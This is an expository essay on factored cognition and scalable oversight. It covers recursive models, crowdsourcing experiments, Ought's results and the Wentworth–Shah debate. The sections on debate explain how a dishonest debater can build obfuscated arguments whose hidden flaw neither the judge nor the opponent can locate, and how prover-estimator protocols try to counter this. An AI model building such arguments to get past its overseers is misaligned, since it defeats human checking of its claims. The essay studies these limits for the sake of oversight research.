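Elkins asked what two expressions evaluate to. The first, (λx.x)(λy.y), applies a function that returns its input to another such function, so the answer is λy.y. The second, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), applies a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so the answer is λw.w. To evaluate the second in small steps, you note that x stands for λw.w, note that y stands for λz.z, and then look up x.

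After those two examples, Affable could evaluate every later expression without human help. These included expressions that raise numbers to powers (the lambda calculus represents numbers as functions) and expressions whose evaluation never ends. Elkins confirmed that the stored steps were correct by reading them as a program.

Two examples can cover everything because the CEK machine, the method Elkins used, has only a few kinds of step. The second example probably mattered because its lookup has to go past y to find x, which never happens in the first. If the details of an expression stay behind closed pointers, a workspace for an enormous expression looks like a workspace for a small one, so the stored steps fit both.

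This goes further than Ought's earlier point that short-term workers could together carry out any computation. Here, people did a small, fixed amount of work and the software did the rest. But Elkins knew how the CEK machine worked before asking the first question and passed that knowledge on to Affable through the two examples, so nobody had to discover it.

### Small contexts, enormous computations

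Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a related result with exact bounds in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. Their recursive model is a language model that can also call and return. A call opens a fresh context containing only a subtask, and a return closes that context and passes back only the answer. The resulting tree of contexts is essentially the same as Mosaic's, with a machine in every workspace.

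Let n be the length of the problem and S(n) the amount of text that one context can hold, where S(n) is at least n. The theorem is that recursive models with contexts of length O(S(n)), meaning at most a constant times S(n), can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exp(O(S(n))) steps, so the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the context. Without recursive calls, a context of length S(n) is enough for about S(n) steps, and for no more than roughly S(n)².

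A computation can be exponentially longer than what each worker must hold because numbering its steps takes few digits. To work out what happens at one step, a worker needs the problem, the step's number and a position in the computer's memory. Forty binary digits are enough to number a trillion steps, and doubling the length of the computation adds only one digit to the step number.

One of the puzzles that Yang and colleagues used makes a good small example. Several scientists are deciding whether to join a project, and the conditions are:

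1. Alice joins or Carol stays out.
2. Alice stays out or Carol joins.
3. Alice or Carol joins.
4. Alice or Carol stays out.
5. Carol or Eve stays out.

The top worker has to determine whether they can all decide in a way that meets every condition. That worker asks a second worker to suppose that Alice joins. The second worker asks two more workers to consider this case, one supposing that Carol also joins and the other that she stays out. The first finds that condition 4 fails and the other that condition 2 fails, so both reply "no", and so does the worker who asked them. The top worker then tries the case where Alice stays out. This also fails, because condition 1 rules out Carol joining and condition 3 rules out her staying out. The answer is therefore no. Reaching it took seven workspaces, none of which held more than the five conditions and two decisions.

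With 30 scientists whose decisions all matter, the full tree could have about two billion workspaces, but nobody would see more than the conditions and 30 decisions.

The theory also bears on the choice between trees and relays. A model working in a single context can replace its notes with a summary whenever they get too long, as a relay does if every player can read all the notes. Such a model can solve any problem that needs no more than about S(n) of memory, and Yang and colleagues proved that no other way of managing a single context does better. Trees with a fixed number of layers don't do better either. Only deep trees do, assuming that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in a reasonable amount of memory, as most computer scientists believe. Ought's Mosaic sessions lasted one hour, which was too short for deep trees.

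### What the proof takes for granted

The condition that S(n) is at least n means every worker can see the entire problem. Yang and colleagues put the original problem at the top of every context in their puzzle experiments. The theorem therefore covers people with short memories and a full view of the problem, but Ought wanted to know about people with a partial view, and its judges saw only fragments. Yang and colleagues also noted that recursion doesn't help to find a fact hidden in a long text unless some worker reads that part or has another way to look it up. Pointers help because they let any worker open any paragraph, but the worker still has to know which one to open.

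The theorem also doesn't limit the amount of work. In the main version of the proof, the workers simulate a simple computer by asking about its past. To find its state after step ten, a worker asks what its state was after step nine and which symbol it was reading. The second question leads to others about where the computer was and what it had written there, and so on back to the start. The number of questions nearly quadruples with each step. By step ten it can reach 716,035, or about 17,900 hours of work at 90 seconds per question.

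Nearly all of those questions are repeats. If the group stores its answers, it has at most 86 different questions to answer, which would take a little over two hours. A single person with a pencil could follow the ten steps in a few minutes. Mosaic had no such store, so a tree of this kind would have been unworkable there, although a group with better software could manage it. Much of the overhead comes from human limits.

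The workers in the proof never make mistakes either. If people answered each of the 86 questions correctly 99% of the time, and any error spoiled the result, the group would be right only 42% of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that errors may build up in deep trees. They noted that trees have one advantage over a single long chain of reasoning, because a worker's rough notes disappear when the worker returns an answer, and a mistake in them can affect other workers only through that answer.

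The most important assumption is that the procedure is already there, which it isn't for a question like which charity to support. The proof builds the computer's rules into the model, just as Elkins started from the rules of the CEK machine. Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, separated the two difficulties with a simple formula. The chance of solving a problem is the sum, over all valid ways of splitting it, of

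(chance of choosing that split) × (chance of carrying it out correctly).

If a group finds a workable split 10% of the time and then carries it out correctly half the time, it will succeed in 5% of attempts. Even perfect execution would raise this only to 10%. Affable and the theorem both set the chance of finding a workable split to 100%.

Wolf and colleagues also found reason to expect that isolation can help with the second factor. When language models wrote programs with several parts, material about one part interfered with the writing of another. Under some assumptions about this interference, the advantage of giving each part its own context grows exponentially with the length of the code. People may benefit similarly from not having to think about everything at once, but only after someone has found a good split.

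Factored evaluation is less exposed to this problem because experts who have read everything supply the decomposition, and the judges only need to check it. The first argument for a structural limit applies to factored generation, where people who have read only part of the material have to find the decomposition themselves.

### Concepts that take months to learn

A student who has spent a term on a graduate mathematics textbook may solve a hard exercise from the end of it in an afternoon. The student has learned concepts that make some approaches look promising and others pointless. A worker with 15 minutes can't read even the first chapter, and it isn't obvious how a thousand such workers could make up for not having those concepts.

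The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the usual extreme case. Someone gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find n and a house x such that the house numbers to the left of x add up to the same total as those to the right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved every puzzle of this type at once. When asked how he found it, he said he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and then it had come to him.

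The puzzle itself is easy to split up. The condition on the two sums simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so you can give each of 451 people a different value of n and ask whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square. One of them will find that 288 × 289/2 = 41,616 = 204², so there are 288 houses and x is 204. Each subtask is self-contained and takes a few seconds with a calculator.

Ramanujan's general answer uses a continued fraction instead. The same condition can be written as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, which means that (2n + 1)/(2x) is very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction for that square root is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). If you cut it off at successive points, every second result gives a solution: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fraction 577/408 gives 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, which is the solution the 451 people found. Once somebody suggests looking at the square root of 2, others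 can do the remaining algebra in pieces, but someone checking whether a single number is a square has no reason to suggest it.

The online essay *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* questions whether HCH, the idealised endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could know everything known to a machine that reasoned like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. The essay accepts that explicit steps are good enough for checking Ramanujan's work. Later mathematicians have proved almost all of his nearly 3,900 results. But none of them has reasoned in his style, so the essay expresses doubt that written-out steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results.

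The best reply in the discussion of the essay is that the tree doesn't have to share the intuition. It could study the machine, work out why its methods succeed, and then use them deliberately. The commenter who suggested this also acknowledged that understanding a tangled computation might take far more work than running it, and might require new theory, for instance about how to judge unproved mathematical claims. Another commenter suggested a more modest goal, in which the tree trusts only computations it can understand within a fixed budget. That would be safer, but the tree would then do without whatever the machine had discovered.

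Another reply is that a very large tree might be able to search through possible ideas instead of relying on someone to have the right one. If each round of distillation worked perfectly and added one layer to a tree in which everyone asks two subquestions, 99 rounds would approximate a tree of about 10^30 people. Nobody knows whether search would work at that scale, and an experiment with eight people can't test it.

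If the argument from concepts is right, the success of groups like Ought's should depend on what their members knew when they joined. Doubling the number of people who haven't taken the course, or giving them better software, should hardly matter, but adding one person who has taken it should matter a great deal. The cubes puzzle fits this prediction because solving it depends mostly on one idea, and Wentworth's story about the relay would fit too. The SAT questions and film reviews don't test the argument, because every participant already had the concepts needed, so whatever went wrong in those tasks needs another explanation.

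### Knowledge that won't go into a subquestion

Experts also know things that they can't put into words. Imagine a vet who watches a video of a lame horse walking and judges whether the trouble is in the hip or the hoof. She is right 90% of the time. Asked for her reasons, she lists three signs, but people who have only that list and the same video are right 65% of the time. The difference of 25 percentage points comes from what she learned by watching several thousand horses, and she can't pass that knowledge on through any subquestion.

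*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on experiments with human debaters, draws a basic distinction between what people know by reasoning step by step and what they know by learning patterns from data. Explicit arguments suit the first kind of knowledge. But Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many situations where they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check at every step.

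Elizabeth Barnes gave an example from the debates, which were about physics. A debater may distrust an opponent's approach because similar approaches have led to a mess. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it gives the judge nothing to examine.

Workers in factored cognition can be experts. Ought assumed that every worker had the same background knowledge, which could include a veterinary degree. If each vet in a tree watches one short clip, the tree can use an impression that none of them could explain, because nobody has to break the impression into smaller steps. But shared background can't supply knowledge that someone builds up while working on the problem. A detective who has spent two years on a case has impressions of the witnesses that a detective arriving for 15 minutes would not share.

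Barnes and Christiano had also been considering another remedy, called learning the prior. Roughly, people would judge how plausible written background knowledge was, and the developers would look for a version that also predicted the data well. Then nobody would have to defend each judgment separately. They expected machine learning experiments or theory to be more useful for developing this than further experiments with people.

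If reasoning relies on tacit knowledge, judges in experiments like Ought's should do well when a step depends on a plain fact and badly when it depends on tone or emphasis. Practice shouldn't remove the difference, but letting judges read a longer passage should, if the impression they need comes from that passage. Ought's film-review results are at least compatible with this. Ambiguous, figurative or indirect evidence contributed to nine of the 21 wrong verdicts, and readers could get the point of the paragraph about Ruth only by reading it whole. But those impressions took a minute to form, so they are weak evidence about impressions that take years.

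### A flaw that nobody can find

The third argument came out of an experiment in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics than they did. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, had described an earlier phase of the work, which was closely related to iterated amplification. Barnes explained on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that debate and amplification use the same tree of questions. In amplification, the developers imitate every part of the tree, while in debate, two opponents who have the tree in their heads follow one path down to something a person can check.

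The early problems came from human limits. Judges recruited online were often inattentive, so the researchers started screening them. A judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, to ensure that the debates were still hard for them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers gave the debates a fixed structure. Some made only true claims that were misleading together, so the researchers let debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer. (That rule would also have helped Ought's experts, whose rebuttals had to be quotations.) Others exploited vague wording, and cross-examination made that harder.

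A dishonest debater could still often build a large argument that contained a fatal error without either side knowing where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims 8,633 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a divisor between 2 and 92, so the debater offers 91 subclaims: 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on up to 92. Exactly one subclaim is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. A judge who checks ten subclaims at random will miss the false one 89% of the time. The same argument for 8,641, which is prime, has 91 true subclaims. A judge who finds no error in ten checks has therefore learned very little about whether all the subclaims are true.

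Anyone can check 91 subclaims, but a 600-digit number has more than 10^299 possible divisors. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Both debaters can therefore be sure that the argument contains a false step, but the honest one still can't say which one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think a number puzzle like this would fool a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find even when they exist. They were worried because they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments didn't look suspicious. To build one, you choose a subclaim that would support your answer, is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong. You then defend that subclaim in the same way. If every claim splits into two subclaims,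 and each false claim splits into one true and one false, then after ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, of which one is false.

Judges can't simply reject long arguments in which every step has to hold, because honest arguments for laypeople look like that too. An expert may reach the answer through a shortcut that rests on experience, and without the shortcut the argument becomes very long. Two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each when less than half of each had been written out. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which is difficult for anyone.

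Before these experiments, the researchers hoped that debate could verify arguments of almost any size, since the opponent would lead the judge to the error. That works if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can trust an argument only if it's small enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough to survive unless it has many errors. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

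Trees without debaters have the same weakness. Barnes explained that in amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split into questions that the assistant can't answer. A tree with such a split may give a wrong answer and still look good until someone unpacks all of it.

The experimental evidence leaves some room for doubt. The update describes examples but doesn't report how often dishonest debaters won. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors in the finished trees, Barnes replied that they hadn't done this systematically. A physicist new to the trees might have spotted some.

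If obfuscation is affecting an experiment, the honest expert should be sure that the other answer is wrong but unable to say which step to attack, and the final verdict should be unreliable even though the judges are right about nearly every step they see. Ought's film-review experiment looks quite different, since its experts could read the entire review in a few minutes and check every claim against it. Following a single path through a tree, as in Most Interesting Branch, would be much more vulnerable to obfuscation on a topic like laser eye surgery, where there may be subclaims that neither expert can settle.

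### Making the accuser point to the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to refute any of them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim down, and they repeat the process until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice scores in proportion to Bob's error when his probability is wrong in the direction she named.

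Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. Bob knows that it isn't, but not why, so he says that exactly one of her 91 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every subclaim a 90/91 probability of being true. If Alice picks the claim that 17 isn't a divisor, she is right, but she scores almost nothing because Bob's probability was only 1/91 away from the truth. She therefore no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

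Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this in general without using much more computation than Alice. On average over many questions, Alice can't profit from a false answer, even if neither of them can settle her subclaims.

But Bob can say the same about 8,641. Alice's 91 subclaims are now all true, but each of his probabilities is still off by only 1/91, so she scores almost nothing for an honest argument. To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold however the errors are related.

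The main example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 66 of 99 studies do, an opponent would have to discredit 17 of the 66 to overturn the majority. If the opponent picks those 17 at random, each of the 66 has a 17/66 chance of being discredited, while the conclusion is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies find the drug effective, discrediting any one of them is enough, and ρ is 50. The same calculation works for other arguments.

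| Argument | ρ | Largest chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim is wrong up to 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five reasons, of which any three are enough | 1.7 | 3% |
| A majority, with 66 of 99 studies in favour | 3.9 | 8% |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 studies in favour | 50 | 100% |
| 91 steps that must all be right | 91 | 100% |

The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because rejecting these claims doesn't lead it to accept false ones. Ought made a similar choice when it rejected many true claims in order to accept few false ones.

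The method also has a practical problem. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, because he has to consider every combination of true and false. That is fine for three subclaims, but not for 99 studies. (The first version of the proof also contained a mistake in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found it, corrected it and joined as authors of the July 2026 revision.)

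Those three and Brown-Cohen then developed a simpler protocol. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support her but most of the 99 do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one. With three layers of such claims, following one path catches her at least 1.7% of the time, and following about 175 paths catches her 95% of the time. The full tree would have 970,299 claims in its bottom layer. Honesty is also each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does.

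Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better. If the best available decomposition has sensitivity ρ at each of d layers, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgments to find a flaw. For fragile arguments this limit is structural in the strict sense, because the judges and debaters in the proof are ideal. The limit depends on the assumption that the protocol treats human judgment as a black box and can't use any connection between judgments. Using such connections can save a lot of work. For example, there are short proofs that 8,641 is prime, and someone who understands why they work doesn't need to check 91 divisors. But that understanding requires concepts that somebody has to learn.

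The severity of the limit depends on how many important arguments are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected stable arguments to be common in empirical science and law, where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, and thought we should distrust any argument that works only if a long series of rough human judgments is exactly right. Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic. Nobody has counted the fragile arguments, and their share probably differs a lot between fields. One wrong step can make a mathematical proof fail, and one wrong line spoiled the relay's program for counting step numbers.

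Ought's rule for film reviews accepted a claim only if all the steps passed, which made every argument fragile. That gives a ρ equal to the number of steps: about four for the trees that Ought tested, and about 152 for the depth-5 trees that it hoped to build. Ought could instead have asked experts for five separate reasons for a claim and required at least three to hold. If judges wrongly reject a sound reason 19% of the time, and their errors are independent, a true claim would then fail about 5% of the time, compared with 65% if all five reasons had to hold. Even if the errors were correlated in the worst possible way, the three-of-five rule would reject at most 32% of true claims. Not every opinion about a film has five separate reasons behind it, but for those that do, Ought could have avoided much of the damage from unreliable judges.

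## Other groups of people who divide up mental work

Around 2010, before Ought's experiments, researchers divided hard work among people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers a few cents to do a small task. Each worker saw only part of the job. The groups often succeeded, even though the workers had less reason to care about the outcome than Ought's participants did. But in most of these experiments, someone who understood the whole job had already decided how to split it.

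### Strangers who shorten a paragraph

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. They found that about 30% of the work on open-ended tasks like these was poor. One worker who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes changed a single character, and another who was asked to reword a phrase replaced one adjective with ten.

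To cope with this, Bernstein and colleagues split each job into three stages. When the job is to shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that could be shorter, and the software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked. Five other workers then rewrite each passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked part. Finally, five new workers vote on the rewrites.

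In a test on five documents, this cut the text to 78–90% of its original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. At the rates the researchers paid, that covered about 26 contributions. A typical contribution took around 40 seconds, so the group spent roughly 17 minutes of work on a paragraph of about 90 words. If one competent editor would need three minutes, the group used about six times as much working time.

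Most of that overhead came from having several workers repeat each stage. The average paragraph had two passages to shorten, so with one worker at each stage it would have needed only five contributions, or a little over three minutes. By this rough estimate, splitting the job added almost no time, and nearly all the extra time went to guarding against bad work by unreliable human workers.

Voting worked better for proofreading than for shortening text. In the proofreading test, 28 of the workers' 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, but the voters usually picked a good one. The group found 33 of the 49 errors in the test documents and fixed 29 of them. In the shortening test, the voters caught only 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites and rejected 15 of the 89 good ones. This 17% false rejection rate is close to the 19% estimated for Ought's judges on sound steps, but the tasks are too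 different for the similarity to mean much.

One failure is especially relevant to factored cognition. A technical sentence described two parts of a key, each with a long description and a short name in brackets. Two workers each shortened one part. One cut the description and the other cut the name, so the two parts no longer matched. Both workers could see the whole paragraph but not each other's edits, so more context would have helped only if it included those edits. But a final reader could have fixed the sentence in seconds, so this failure doesn't look structural.

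Bernstein and colleagues also tested how well strangers understand a written request, which matters for any scheme that depends on subquestions. Ten office staff and students, and one of the researchers, wrote instructions for small editing and research jobs, and five workers tried to follow each set. On average, 88% of the workers understood what the writer wanted, and 71% returned a flawless result. Misunderstandings were typical with two-part requests. For example, some workers who were asked for a picture and proof that it was free to use found only the picture. Several of the jobs were as simple as tidying a list or changing a passage to the present tense, so a 29% failure rate is a warning for anyone planning a tree with dozens of subquestions.

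### Articles written one fact at a time

CrowdForge, a system that Carnegie Mellon researchers published in 2011, further limited what each worker saw. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "Getting there". Other workers each found one fact for one heading and linked to its source. A third group turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph, and the software put the paragraphs in order.

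The researchers produced five articles this way. On average, each article took 36 small tasks and cost $3.26. For comparison, they paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone.

| | Written by a group | Written by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 5 | 8 |
| Average length | 658 words | 393 words |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.01 | 3.75 |

The raters were other Mechanical Turk workers, who gave the matching article in the Simple English Wikipedia 3.95. The group's articles also varied less in quality. This result is much more encouraging than any of Ought's, but the experiment matched the group and the individual writers on pay, not time. Somebody who gets $3.05 for an entire article has good reason to stop early, and the experiment didn't measure how well one person would have done with the group's combined hours. In another task, a group compared several family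 cars in 54 small steps for $3.70. The researchers couldn't get anyone to do it alone, even for more money, but that is better evidence of what people will do for a few dollars than of how well the reasoning divides.

An encyclopedia article is also unusually easy to divide. The paragraph on getting to New York barely depends on the one about its neighbourhoods, and a mediocre paragraph lowers the article's rating only a little. A reading comprehension question has one right answer, and a single bad summary can lead to a wrong one. In the terms of the debate research, the articles were stable, while many of Ought's problems were fragile.

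Even so, a bad outline for one of the five articles affected every later stage. The researchers then had 20 people write outlines for another article and another 20 each merge three of those outlines. Raters preferred the merged outline 61% of the time. Ought had mostly combined people's answers using votes and percentiles. This result suggests that having someone read several attempts and write a better one may also work well, provided that person can take in three attempts at once.

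An earlier attempt with less structure had worked badly. Smus, one of CrowdForge's builders, writes in *Crowdsourcing articles with mechanical turk* that a student had set up a wiki where workers could write articles together. Few finished the task despite high pay, and interviews suggested that these workers were used to very short, repetitive jobs. As in Ought's relay, they had a shared document and could organise the work however they liked, but they had much less interest than Ought's participants in making it succeed.

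CrowdForge's hardest test was turning a scientific paper into a newspaper article. Two professional journalists helped the researchers plan the work, and the finished plan had 31 kinds of subtask and cost about $100 to carry out. At first, workers got the whole paper and had to say what a general reader most needed to know. That was too much for them, so the researchers gave them only the abstract and an example from another paper.

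Four people with relevant expertise rated the results out of 7. The opening paragraphs scored between 1.25 and 6.25, and one of the journalists was impressed that seven of the first ten contained the main finding. Descriptions of the scientists' methods scored lower, between 1.8 and 4.4. An abstract is a summary by people who know the entire study, so it acted as one of Ought's oracles. For the descriptions, workers had to read and condense a whole experiment themselves. You would expect this difference in scores if much of the success came from the abstract, although describing a method may also be harder than reporting a result.

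Familiar procedures can be split even more finely. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues found in *Break It Down* (2015) that people doing arithmetic, sorting and transcription in very small pieces took longer overall but produced better work. Sorting shows why. Ranking 16 photographs from best to worst is hard to do in one go, but a standard sorting method reduces it to at most 49 choices between two photographs. Each choice is a self-contained subtask, and nobody has to invent the procedure.

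### When the workers make the plan

In the experiments so far, the researchers designed the stages. Ought noted in 2022 that a designer can divide up a task in advance, but that a system scales better if it divides up the task itself as it works. Mosaic participants had to do the latter, since they decided which subquestions to ask.

The closest earlier experiment is Turkomatic, by Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012). A worker solves a task if it is simple enough and otherwise divides it into smaller steps, which other workers solve or divide in the same way. 1cademy, a website of study notes, describes this as a continuous loop of pricing, dividing and solving. Apart from the pricing, Turkomatic is very similar to a Mosaic tree.

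Kulkarni and colleagues found that workers who planned without supervision were partly successful. Quality improved substantially when the person who requested the work changed the plan or asked for new solutions. According to 1cademy, planning succeeded for an interesting range of tasks when the workers were more knowledgeable and the requester could review and edit their work in progress.

Those two remedies point to different causes. If knowledgeable workers plan better from the same partial view, the original problem came from human limits. A requester, however, also knows what the whole job is for, so a requester who fixes a bad plan may be relying on the overview that factored cognition tries to do without.

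Ought's Mosaic participants were probably better planners than the average Mechanical Turk worker, but they still finished only a few questions. That counts somewhat against blaming the planners' ability, although the participants had little practice or time.

A good plan from somebody who has read everything isn't always enough either. The experts who planned the film-review arguments had read everything, and Ought's judges still got many of the claims wrong. The plans may have been poor, but Ought also rejected a whole argument if one step failed, whereas most of the successful crowd tasks could still succeed with a few bad contributions.

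### Wentworth's argument from companies

John Wentworth, who had heard a bleak account of the relay, thought its result was predictable without an experiment. In his view, anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide up mental work. He thinks they fail because coordination and good interfaces, meaning clear ways for one part of the work to connect with another, are scarce. He rejects the usual explanation, office politics, because he thinks most people in bureaucracies are decent and trying to help.

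One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. A business owner knows what the deal should achieve but little about law, and a lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth expects that an owner who is also a legal expert would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing with software, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer working with a programmer. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he doesn't think they have found a good general solution.

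The lawyer and the owner have difficulties even though they can talk for as long as they like, which is more worrying for Ought's isolated workers. But the lawyer and the owner start with different knowledge, and neither can easily tell what the other needs to hear. Factored cognition assumes workers with the same background, so the contract case is more like a layperson supervising an expert than a tree of equally informed people.

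An engineer who replied to Wentworth said that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. They have to do this, the engineer said, because all abstractions leak, a problem that shared background doesn't remove. An abstraction is a simple description that lets you use a part without knowing how it works, and it leaks when one of the hidden details turns out to matter.

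In an invented example, a team is building a device that uses a laser to measure distances up to 200 metres, but the returning light is only a quarter as strong as it needs to be. One worker gets the self-contained subtask "Find a laser four times as strong that runs on the same battery", and correctly replies that there isn't one. A colleague who knew about the software could have suggested averaging 16 pulses, which reduces random noise by a factor of four. Another might have known that the customer never measures anything more than 100 metres away, where a wall returns four times as much light as it does at 200 metres. The worker with the laser question has no reason to think of either solution.

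The engineer had often worked on the algorithms, laser, electronics and customer requirements for a single project. They weren't the best person for each job, but the best solution to a problem in one area was often in another. The engineer thought such a project would collapse if 100 people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced the original ten.

A tree can deal with some leaks if somebody expects them. For example, the person at the top could ask "What could we change to make this device work at 200 metres?" and get suggestions about the laser, the software and the requirements. But if nobody expects a leak, the worker who could have spotted it needs to be there when the subject comes up. Another critic compared factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving, so you can't speak up when a colleague proposes something you tried last week.

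Defenders of decomposition point to large projects that people have completed, such as chip factories and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Wentworth agrees that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well, but he claims that people can't do this for problems in general. If a plan requires splitting hundreds of problems, a single one that nobody can split may be enough to make the plan fail.

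### How much do ordinary teams lose?

One reader objected that companies obviously achieve things no individual could, and that start-ups with more employees tend to sell for more. Wentworth answered that 100 people working for a month also put in 100 times as many hours as one person. He also thought that success leads to hiring more often than the reverse, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. The question for factored cognition is whether a group can match one person when nobody in the group does a large share of the work.

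Another reader suggested a rough rule, based on a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would then work ten times as fast as one person. A job that takes one person 100 hours would take the team ten hours, or 1,000 hours of combined work. That is ten times the work one person would do alone, so the overhead is ten. In general, a team of n people would have an overhead of √n.

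For a group of eight, like those in the Mosaic sessions, this rule gives an overhead of just under three, while Mosaic's was estimated at about 20. If the rule is even roughly right, most of Mosaic's overhead came from keeping people isolated, making them write everything down and using small tasks, and relatively little came from the size of the group. However, the reader called the rule a crackpot model, and programmers on a months-long project have much more time to make up for the time spent getting organised.

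### Would identical, well-meaning workers do better?

Wei Dai objected that Wentworth had not explained why the failures of companies should carry over to something like HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. In economic models of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient, most of the inefficiency disappears if people have the same interests. The copies in HCH want the same thing, and in theory there is unlimited free labour to coordinate them. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth was too confident in this argument.

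Wentworth had read some of the same economics and drawn a different lesson. Groups find it hard to work out which contributions led to a success or a failure, and he thought missing information was at least as much to blame as selfishness. He had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems, even though most of the people there seemed to share the company's goals and weren't competing for credit.

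A third participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiating stopped. Before that, it had been hard to know how much a walk was worth to one person and how much the risk mattered to the others, even though nobody had been acting selfishly.

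Dai accepted the example, but replied that detailed and costly work isn't necessarily a problem when labour is free. So the disagreement depends partly on which kind of limit is at issue. If labour is free, honest workers who lack information can keep asking questions until they have it. Ought's participants worked in one-hour sessions, and each question took up some of that time.

Rohin Shah, who had forecast the relay's difficulties, also thought the comparison with companies was too pessimistic. He pictured the workers as AI systems trying to do the task, without the other goals people have. They would also be copies of one system, so they would need to develop a good way of working together only once. If learning to write useful subquestions takes ten hours of practice, 1,000 different people would need 10,000 hours in total, but 1,000 copies would still need only ten. Players in Ought's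 relay had little practice, averaging fewer than three turns each, so this difference could be very large.

Wentworth accepted this point. He thought that if HCH depends on such protocols, they should be central to the proposals, and that testing them on people should be a high priority. He gave Ought some credit for having done so. When another reader suggested that 90% or even 99% of a tree's work could go into organising and checking the rest, he was less impressed, because the tree would first have to work out how to do that, which he thought was about as hard as the original problem. (If only 1% of the work goes into the problem itself, the overhead is at least 100.)

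Shah's last difference was size. A hundred rounds of Christiano's scheme would approximate a group far larger than any human organisation, which could use strategies that no company can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that while this might reverse at some enormous size, you could say that about anything. Shah agreed that size is a reason for hope only if small groups already do slightly better than individuals, and he felt fairly good about small teams.

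Shah and Wentworth disagreed less about small teams than their general positions suggest. Shah thought a coalition of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone, once they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of his own copies would do much better than he does. He expected a larger group to do fine too, but mainly because it wouldn't end up using very many of the copies. He suspected most people would say the same about their own copies, and that most of them would be wrong.

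### Answers that spread because they persuade

Wentworth also described how a tree can fail even if every worker is honest. A worker far down the tree ignores the question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping enough, each worker above passes it on. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and workers will have to choose between them. The messages that reach the top will be the ones workers found hardest to leave out, whether or not they are true.

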